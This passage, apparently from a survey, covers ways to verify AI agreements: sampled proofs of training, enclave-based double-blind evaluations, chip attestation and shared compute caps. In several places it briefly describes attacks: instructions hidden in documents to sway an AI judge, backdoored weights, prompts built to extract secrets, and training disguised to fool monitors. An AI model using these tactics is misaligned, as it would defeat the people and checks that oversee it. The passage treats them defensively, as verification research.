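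A trainer that slipped in 300 false updates would have a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of escaping detection. The fingerprints also reveal changes made between updates. When Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its fingerprint, the software detected every attempt. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The software already works, unlike the proposal for frontier models, and researchers can use it to submit certified runs to a public leaderboard.

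The verifier must instead trust a program that runs on the trainer's own machine. The program picks the updates and signs the record, and its code and keys are scrambled to make them hard to read. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract the keys, alter the program or imitate it. Attempts at this kind of scrambling have a poor record, and cryptographers broke the well-known 2003 design that Liu and Sharma cite soon after it was published. The assumption may be good enough for a leaderboard. But a government or a leading AI company could assign a team to breaking the program, and a single success would let it sign any record it liked. To confirm that a record belongs to a particular model, the verifier also has to see the final weights, which rival developers would refuse to show.

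### Will the cost come down?

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early plan for verifying limits on training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, developers would keep enough records for inspectors to confirm how they had produced those weights, and governments would track who owned the chips. Shavit doubted that cryptographic proofs would work for this, because they "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs. In a 2025 review, Mauricio Baker and others estimated that such proofs multiply the computation required by about 500,000, and warned that a proof would reveal the model's design. At that overhead, 300 checks in the example would take 1,500 times as much computation as the training.

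Researchers continued to express doubts in 2026. In August, Allen and colleagues called training substantially harder to prove than inference and treated which statements can feasibly be proved as an open question. In October, Liang and colleagues, who build such proof systems, said that proving every backward pass of a large language model was impractical with current techniques.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these judgements apply to a method that converts the model to whole numbers and proves the entire computation. Their design instead proves floating-point operations, which takes more computation per operation and rules out the sum-check. It saves computation by proving far fewer operations.

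They are probably right that sampled proofs will come to need less compute. In 2026, the overhead for inference proofs fell from thousands of times the original computation to less than 100 times. If training proofs reached FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving every operation in 300 full training steps would take 22% to 28% as much compute as the run. The obvious way to reach that overhead is to train in integers, which would make the sum-check usable again, but no frontier developer currently does all its training in 8-bit integers.

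Faster chips alone may help less than their makers suggest. Xia and colleagues describe a system that sped up the sum-check almost 8 times but the whole proof at most 1.64 times, because other parts became the bottleneck. Their own four improvements to an inference prover only reduced its time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They recommend committing during training and proving only selected steps later, which is also the core of the June proposal.

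Even at an overhead of 10, proving every step of a frontier training run would take as much compute as ten such runs, so the sceptics' conclusion still holds for complete proofs.

### One declared run

If the full system worked, a valid set of proofs would show that the committed weights came from a recorded run, that the run very probably followed its declared plan in all but a small share of steps, and that the declared compute stayed within the limit. The proofs would not show that the model is safe, or that the data were harmless beyond what the agreed filter tests.

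The compute total can miss training done before the declared run. The trainer commits to its starting weights, but the basic protocol doesn't prove that they were random. A developer with a limit of 40 units could secretly train for 60 units, then declare a 40-unit run that starts from the resulting weights. The total would be wrong even though every step of the declared run was genuine. Requiring the trainer to generate the starting weights by a public rule would prevent this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as an extension that isn't ready. A developer could also use an undeclared model to write the training data, and the total would not include the compute spent on that model.

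An undeclared training run has no specification, no chain of hashes and no tap on the cables. A developer's proofs for its declared runs would all remain valid even if it trained a larger model on a second cluster. Shavit's plan addresses this case more directly, because every chip would save snapshots whether or not its owner had declared a run. However, the plan works only for chips that inspectors can find.

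## Evaluating secret models inside secure hardware

When a developer proves its model's score on a safety test, it sees the questions, so an evaluator can safely use each set only once. An enclave, the part of a chip that hides code and data from the machine's owner, can keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the evaluator. It also runs the test at close to normal speed, without FlashProve's overhead or restriction to short texts.

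Evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions from developers. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. An evaluator with a model's weights could run the test on her own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators without privacy of their own have trouble convincing others that they are independent.

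### A rehearsal with five questions

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried out such an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, in place of a confidential test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe what happened:

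1. Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, next to a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the made-up versions, and submitted it with rules on how it could use the real ones.
3. Both organisations read the program, checked what software the enclave was running and signed their approval.
4. The enclave, which combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, received the model and the questions over encrypted connections and ran the test.
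5. It sent the result to the researcher, deleted everything else and shut down.

The researcher learned the result, and neither organisation had to give the other its asset. But the researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time working out what they were agreeing to. Some of them asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

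The pilot did not solve the problems of scale. A large evaluation needs many GPUs, and someone has to schedule the work and pay for it. Trask and colleagues also warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model's design.

### Gemini and the hidden prompts

In August 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from 2025, with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own secret prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. According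 to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

The two sides can't read all the code together, because the developer's code for running its model is also a trade secret. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the developer shows most of the code and blacks out the rest. The enclave lets the blacked-out lines call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays, and none of these functions can send data out. The evaluator doesn't know what those lines calculate, but she can be sure they won't send her questions to the developer. She can black out parts of her own program in the same way.

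The test result still has to leave the enclave, and its size limits how much secret information it can carry. A single score can't hold the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But the test program could leak something small, such as the number of layers, by encoding it in the last two digits of a percentage. The developer therefore has to check how the program calculates and rounds its result.

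NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

### How a chip vouches for its software

Before either side uploads a secret, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end is a real enclave running the agreed software. Attestation provides this in six steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key $k$ from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
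2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
4. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that she uses only once.
5. The chip signs everything together:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(\text{hashes of the software},\ \text{fresh public key},\ \text{nonce}\big).$$

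6. The evaluator checks the certificate, the signature, the nonce and the hashes. If they are all right, she encrypts her questions with the fresh key and sends them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

The nonce stops the host from replaying a report that the chip signed before someone changed the software. If the report did not include a fresh key, a host could show the evaluator a report from a genuine enclave and then collect her questions on an ordinary machine.

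A hash identifies a file but does not show what the file does. Programmers therefore prepare the software so that the same public source code always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the file and compare hashes, and one published mismatch is enough to expose a swapped program. The GPU needs an attestation too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system that requests attestations from both the processor and the GPU before it sends any data.

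### What attested tests cost

Attesting only the software doesn't show which model the developer uploaded. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties these hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which loads only weights with the same hash. Each reply comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model, so customers get the kind of assurance that FlashProve offers, but they have to trust a chip maker.

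The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table's last column shows the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
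| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The model ran only 10% slower in the enclave than on the same four cores without it, but the enclave more than doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU raised the price far more. In total, a token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a processor outside an enclave.) At these rates, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take a month and cost $290 in the enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU.

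Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this. Both pilots' reports put the slowdown on an H100 below 5%, a figure Trask and colleagues take from a 2023 article by Nvidia's own engineers. The figure is less certain for models too large for one GPU. The machines in the Gemini pilots had one H100 each, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and its GPUs would have to encrypt the data they constantly exchange. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, still lists the overhead at the scale of large language models as an open problem.

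### Trusting the chip maker and the building

The evaluator still has to trust the chip maker, because the chip's lowest layers of software are secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable partly because every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company can't prepare a special version for a particular victim. The maker must also protect its keys, since anyone who stole them could certify a fake chip.

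An enclave protects the weights only while they are inside it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives insecure backups as an example of a risk that it doesn't cover.

Trask and colleagues' argument that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat holds only if the cloud company can't break into the chip by itself. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the leading enclaves, including Intel's and AMD's. The equipment for one attack, TEE.fail, published in October 2025, cost under $1,000, and the attack also undermined attestations for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their enclaves to withstand such physical attacks, and Nvidia pointed to physical controls, so in practice customers have to rely on locks and guards.

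Software flaws are easier to handle because the maker can issue an update, and evaluators can check the attestation to see which version a chip is running and refuse older ones. An update may not stop an attacker with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues, writing a few months before TEE.fail, had relied on encrypted memory to keep such attackers out.

In the Gemini pilots, the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so Google physically controlled the machines used to test its own model. This probably matters little for a set of chat prompts. By tampering with the test, Google would risk its cloud business, which depends on customers trusting its enclaves, for a slightly better score on a model it had already released.

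The same arrangement would be much weaker between states. A bank that rents an enclave mainly wants protection from a dishonest technician or another customer, and it can sue the cloud company if something goes wrong. A government that hosts a rival's most capable model has the laboratories and time to attack the hardware, and it doesn't have to worry about being sued. The three chip makers are also American, so China would have to believe that US agencies had neither the companies' keys nor a hidden way in.

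Methods from warhead inspection would help, such as choosing the chips at random, taking some of the others apart and keeping the machine under joint guard. The two sides could also destroy the machine after the test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. If the audit ran on one American chip and one Chinese chip, each government could believe the result from its own. But each would also have to load its model into a chip made by the other side, and one compromised chip is enough to leak the weights.

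### Hazards that appear only in combination

Two models can pass every test separately and still cause harm together. Pricing agents from two companies might learn to follow each other's increases until customers pay far too much, even though neither proposes a deal. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that a user can also deliberately combine models to cause harm. A capable model that refuses dangerous requests does the difficult but harmless-looking steps, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse does the rest.

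To test for such hazards, the developers could each run their own model and let the two exchange messages. Neither would have to share its weights, but each could read everything the other's model wrote, and so learn how it bargains and when it gives in. Each could also run a better-behaved model in place of its real one during the test.

If both models run in one enclave, only the verdict has to leave it. The enclave hashes the two models, lets them interact in, say, 1,000 simulated negotiations, counts the bad outcomes and reports whether the number is below an agreed limit. Even the verdict can reveal private information, though. Developer A could submit a model that behaves badly only if B's model accepts a price below 50, and would then learn from a failed test that B's model does accept such a price. Requiring A to submit the model that its customers use, and checking that the hashes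 match, makes this much harder.

The number of tests grows as it does for satellites. Five developers with four models each have 160 pairs of models from different developers, and testing groups of three would add more.

MPC on secret-shared weights could run the same test without requiring everyone to trust a chip maker. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from MPC and homomorphic encryption at 100 to 10,000 times. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reports that a method based on the MPC system SIGMA took about a fifteenth as long as the best proof system then available to run one pass through a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. That proof system needed up to 15 minutes, so the SIGMA-based method would need up to about a minute per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives a slower figure of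 hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods in general.

The next table compares these speeds for models of about 8 billion parameters. The enclave's speed is the speed of Schnabl and colleagues' GPU minus 5%.

| Method | One negotiation of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Both models in one GPU enclave | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| MPC at one minute per token | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
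| MPC at 200 seconds per token | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |

Protecting against a developer that breaks the protocol would increase the MPC times. In the two-party satellite experiment, this protection multiplied the time by 130.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a newer protocol that lets a user send hidden questions to two servers that don't collude. It is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and adds no work for the servers beyond running the model, but it requires the model's weights to be public, so it can't be used for secret models. Of these options, only an enclave is practical now for two secret models. MPC is still practical for combining a few results afterwards, such as adding up the incidents in each developer's own tests.

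### A model as the neutral party

Some joint limits are hard to write as a formula. For example, two developers might agree not to pursue research programmes that together would enable someone to build a biological weapon. A human expert could read both programmes and judge whether they break the agreement, but neither developer may want to show its programme to anyone. Shumailov and colleagues have proposed using an AI model instead. The model would run in an enclave, read both developers' documents, answer the agreed question and retain no data.

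Duddu and He built a prototype. In one of their examples, two institutions with secret lists of suspicious bank accounts want to know which types of fraud appear on both lists. Ordinary MPC can find identical entries, but it can't easily recognize, as a language model can, that "shell company routing funds" and "front business with pass-through transfers" describe similar schemes.

The enclave hides the documents from the machine's owner, but the model may still repeat them in its answer, especially if one party writes questions designed to extract them. Duddu and He therefore trained the model to resist such questions and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive details. They report negligible leakage, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points.

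Having an agreed AI model assess a developer's documents inside secure hardware comes close to using an ideal trusted third party, but the model can make mistakes. A developer could hide instructions in its documents that push the model towards a favourable verdict. Attestation would show that the agreed model gave the answer, but not that the answer was right. Rivals would also have to agree on who trains the model, and a backdoor in its weights would be very hard to find. The proposal seems most useful for screening, with human experts deciding the cases that the model flags.

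### Letting people see the secrets

AI companies currently rely more on people than on enclaves for this kind of outside checking. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

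People can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Before OpenAI announced those agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how the company monitored its internal AI agents. They found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. No set of questions in an enclave would have uncovered this, because the gap was in the company's procedures, not in a model's answers. However, an enclave keeps an evaluator's questions secret from the developer, and no one can soften its results by persuasion.

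Access doesn't guarantee useful findings, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses this problem. Access also depends on the company's consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. An enclave wouldn't have changed that, since the developer still has to upload the model.

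Embedded evaluators have an advantage in checking a joint limit, because one organisation can work inside several companies. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its contracts allowed it to combine what they learn, it could, like the satellite companies' clearing house, add up the two companies' figures and report only whether the total was within a cap. It would also share the clearing house's weakness, since it is hard to think of an organisation that both American and Chinese developers would let in.

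## A compute cap shared by rival AI developers or states

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately slowing its development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Several proposals since then would limit computing power, because inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas.

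A cap can apply to the total compute that rivals use for training, like the cap of 100 that developers A, B and C share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In its example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

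### One fortnight under the cap

Suppose A, B and C may use at most 100 million chip-hours for training every two weeks. They could check this by combining tools that the other cases used separately:

1. They list their chips. Each developer commits to the serial numbers and locations, and an auditor compares them with the chip makers' sales records. A lists 500,000 chips. Two weeks have 336 hours, so A has to account for 168 million chip-hours.
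2. They log the work. Software records who ran each job, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. Staff and AI classifiers then label each job. A's training jobs add up to 40 million chip-hours.
3. They commit to the logs. Each developer publishes the root of a hash tree over its log and a commitment to its training total, with a zero-knowledge proof that the two match.
4. An auditor checks samples. A random number drawn after the commitments determines which entries she examines.
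5. They add the totals privately. The developers enter the committed 40, 35 and 20 into an MPC protocol.
6. They publish the answer, which is yes. Nobody learns that the total was 95.

| Step | Main tool | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| List the chips | Sales records, serial numbers, site visits | Chip makers, inspectors and whoever tracks resales |
| Log the work | Logging software, meters | The developer's engineers, unless independent sensors check them |
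| Commit | Hash tree, zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the hash function and proof system are sound |
| Check samples | Reruns, proofs, interviews | The auditor, and the hardware that she uses for reruns |
| Add the totals | Secret sharing with checksums | Nobody outside the group |
| Publish | Signatures from all parties | Nobody, but the parties need a rule for refusals |

A can't leave a job out of the log, because the entries would then add up to less than 168 million chip-hours. It would have to label the job as something else, such as idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle. For A, that would be about 12 million chip-hours, more than half of what C uses for training. The auditor therefore has to check the entries for idle chips as carefully as the ones for training.

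Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that a company has labelled as not improving capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute under that label actually went into improving capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

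The parties also need to agree on units, because developers own many types of chip. Dean and Larsen would count them all as equivalents of one standard chip, using published ratios. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in this kind of accounting create loopholes. For example, the parties have to decide whether failed runs count, and who counts the compute that an outside supplier used to produce training data.

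If the total exceeds the cap, the parties don't know who should cut back, and the compute has already been used. They could reduce this problem by calculating the total twice, first from each developer's plan for the fortnight and later from its log. If the planned total exceeds the cap, the developers can bargain or fall back on agreed quotas before anyone breaks the limit.

A cap on each company's share needs no private addition, because each company can prove its own share. But rivals could also apply 15% to their combined compute. If developer $i$ spends $c_i$ on capabilities out of a total of $T_i$, the limit is

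$$\sum_i c_i \le 0.15\sum_i T_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i (20c_i - 3T_i) \le 0,$$

which is again a single sum. Suppose A, B and C spend 40, 35 and 20 million chip-hours on capabilities, out of 168, 250 and 250 million. They enter 296, −50 and −350, which add up to −104, so the limit holds. A is at 24% but B and C have left enough room. Under this version, a developer could also cheat by overstating its total. Inspectors can deal with that by asking to see the chips, which is much easier than finding chips that a developer has hidden.

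### Banks and private sums

The private addition has a precedent in finance. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed it after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Financial companies treated their leverage and their exposure to other firms as trade secrets, and until a 2010 law, even AIG and Lehman Brothers had no duty to report them. The proposal was meant to let regulators and the public see the totals without seeing any one firm's figures.

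Their protocol uses masks that cancel out, like the phones' masks in secure aggregation. They demonstrated it on data the Federal Reserve had already published about the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010.

Abbe and colleagues expected that a consortium of firms using the method would quickly gain widespread acceptance. No regulator is publicly known to have adopted it. One likely reason is that a regulator can order each bank to hand over its figures, and learns more from those than from a total. Rival states have no regulator above them, so they have more use for a private sum than banks do.

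The protocol doesn't guarantee truthful inputs, so Abbe and colleagues would rely on random examinations and legal penalties, as regulators already do. They also argue that privacy removes the main motive for lying. That is plausible for a bank that only wants to hide its positions from competitors. But a developer under a compute cap also has a motive to lie so that it can use more compute, and privacy doesn't weaken that motive.

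Nearly all the expense of a joint cap lies in checking whether the three numbers are true. Adding them takes very little computation. Three banks exchange six random numbers, and Abbe and colleagues call the computation extremely fast even for several thousand participants. A yes-or-no answer with secret checksums takes more work, but as a rough estimate it should need a few megabytes of messages and a few seconds, mostly for messages to cross an ocean. The sampled proofs proposed for one $100 million training run would cost millions of dollars, including the cost of the slower training they require.

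### Six layers of checking

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm that declared work was what the developer said it was, and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The RAND working paper, published in July 2025, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

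| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted chips rerun some of the declared work | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers |
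| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues say that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. If each layer missed a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. In practice, one decision by a cheater can defeat several layers. A secret cluster would have neither taps nor sensors, and a small, loyal team would leave few people who might report it or accidentally reveal it in an interview.

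The layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved tasks they list include making suitable taps, building computers that both sides can guard, and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

### Recognising training from a power cable

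Inspectors can measure a chip's electricity use without its owner's cooperation. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software using power and other measurements recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and as of April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against operators who disguise their work.

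Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since run such a test on a small scale. He used a sensor coil to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU. A program learned what the current looked like while the GPU was idle or running inference, and treated anything else as suspicious. Although the program was given no examples of training workloads, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

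The program detected all 188 episodes of training that he hid among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. If the episodes were independent, the miss rate for similar ones would be below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, A's 500,000 chips would raise about 57,000 false alarms an hour, but one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, so an auditor could disregard an alarm that occurs on only a few chips.

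The method depends on the operator making an honest reference recording. If the recording leaves out idle time, the program raises an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with nothing to reveal the failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and probably repeat it when the operator changes its software.

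Kimpson's set-up suits a site where no training is allowed. A may train for 40 million chip-hours, so the alarm at its sites would often correctly detect permitted training. The auditor could instead add up the time each chip spends in the alarm state and compare the total with the training hours in A's log.

### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen call their regular reports "verified compute allocation disclosures". They argue that logging, labelling and an ordinary audit would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. Nobody has tested this estimate in a real audit, and Dean and Larsen are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

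An error of 6% could hide a breach when the declared total is near the cap. If A, B and C each used 6% more compute than they declared, a declared total of 95 would mean a true total of 100.7. To be confident that the true total was below 100, they would have to cap the declared total at about 94. For a share cap, the effect depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. A company that reports spending 15% of its compute on capabilities could be spending 15.9% if the error is 6% of that figure, or 21% if it is 6% of all the company's compute.

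Dean and Larsen say the greatest difficulties include compute outside the company and capabilities research labeled as something else. They recommend that companies explicitly deny both in their disclosures, and that the disclosures carry legal liability, as financial reports do. Executives would then have a reason to investigate their own staff, since they could face penalties. This helps against a secret project the leadership doesn't know about, but much less if the leadership ordered it.

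The labels also need a definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for one that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by describing their work differently. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would stop a company from using its remaining compute for safety research or for serving customers, which spreads information about what the models can do.

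### Inference first, or training too?

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against staking most technical and political effort on that approach, but doesn't oppose work on it. In inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a complete pause on training. The alternative Lui describes is training verification, in which inspectors confirm that training stays within agreed limits. This is harder but lets some training continue. The plan *AI 2040* would begin with inference-only verification and add verified training later.

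It is easier to start by verifying inference, because the weights stay fixed and an auditor can rerun a reply in seconds. However, inference is no longer clearly separate from training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Dean and Larsen classify these attempts as internal inference, although they are a large part of improving the next model. A developer could generate them on verified chips and train on them elsewhere.

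A cap on the amount of training may not require verifying the training itself. The auditor could count every chip-hour as training unless the developer shows that it was used for something else. If A shows that 116 million of its 168 million chip-hours served permitted models, the other 52 million would count toward its cap, including 12 million when its chips were idle. A can lower that count by proving that those chips were idle. This rule never requires the auditor to look inside a training run, so it keeps the most valuable secrets private. But the parties couldn't use it to limit the size of any one model, because A could use its allowance on one enormous model or ten small ones. Nor could they use it to ban certain data or training methods.

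### Proofs, reruns, sensors or people

Proofs and reruns both confirm declared work, but proofs take far more compute. Rerunning 1% of A's inference takes about 1% of the compute used for all of A's inference, while proving the same 1% at FlashProve's overhead takes 72% to 94%. A rerun takes less compute because someone else's computer has access to the weights. Rivals therefore need a machine that both trust with the weights, which a proof doesn't require.

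Neither method detects undeclared work. Sensors and taps can, if inspectors know where the chips are. The sensible arrangement is probably to rerun most samples on jointly guarded computers, reserve proofs for models that a developer won't load onto any shared machine, and use sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. The researchers don't form rival camps. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes more than a hundred people discussing proofs, reruns, sensors and secure hardware on the same day in May.

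Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think the two governments needn't wait for any of these tools. Their article in AI Frontiers proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors get broad physical access to AI companies. The inspectors could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would catch many things a sensor can't, such as a manager asking staff to relabel a project.

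Letting inspectors read a company's code and messages would also give up most of the privacy that the other methods are meant to protect. The inspectors will learn what the company plans to build and how, and that disclosure can't be undone. Governments might accept this in an emergency, when they fear the technology more than each other's spies, but companies would fight it at other times.

### Whether the cap limits the danger

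A cap on compute is useful only if compute predicts how dangerous a system is, and better algorithms make that prediction less reliable. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a cap of 100 units would allow developers to do what takes 800 units today. The parties could halve the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and that rate is partly secret.

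Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that limits on training runs alone create a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods while the limit is in place, then use them all at once when it is lifted. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. He therefore prefers to limit all the compute used for AI research, including the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would go further by restricting dangerous research itself as well as large training runs.

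A cap on a share of compute has a different weakness, which is that the amount it allows grows as companies buy more chips. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. (The 66% includes compute that serves customers and also feeds into training.) If the company's total compute doubled every year, capabilities research would use as much compute as before in a little over two years.

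One alternative is to restrict which models may do AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a rule that companies may only use models for this research once they are a certain number of months old. They rate compute caps as similar or slightly better and would ideally combine the two. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers blocking the internal use of new models. Lifland points out that even this rule requires accounting for all compute, since a company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

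Another option is to tie limits to risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that a company would then have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, whereas a plain compute cap would make that choice harder. But risk assessments are subjective, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. A count of chip-hours is a cruder measure, but it is harder to manipulate.

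Researchers also disagree about where the compute for safety research should come from. Dean and Larsen would take it from capabilities research and give much of the rest to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model and reaches a rather different result. Taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results rest on assumptions about how much each unit of compute improves safety, so they are more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for settling it.

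Baker and colleagues treat the question of whether a compute cap keeps models safe as separate from verification. Even if inspectors prove that a model was trained with fewer operations than the cap allows, the model may still be dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

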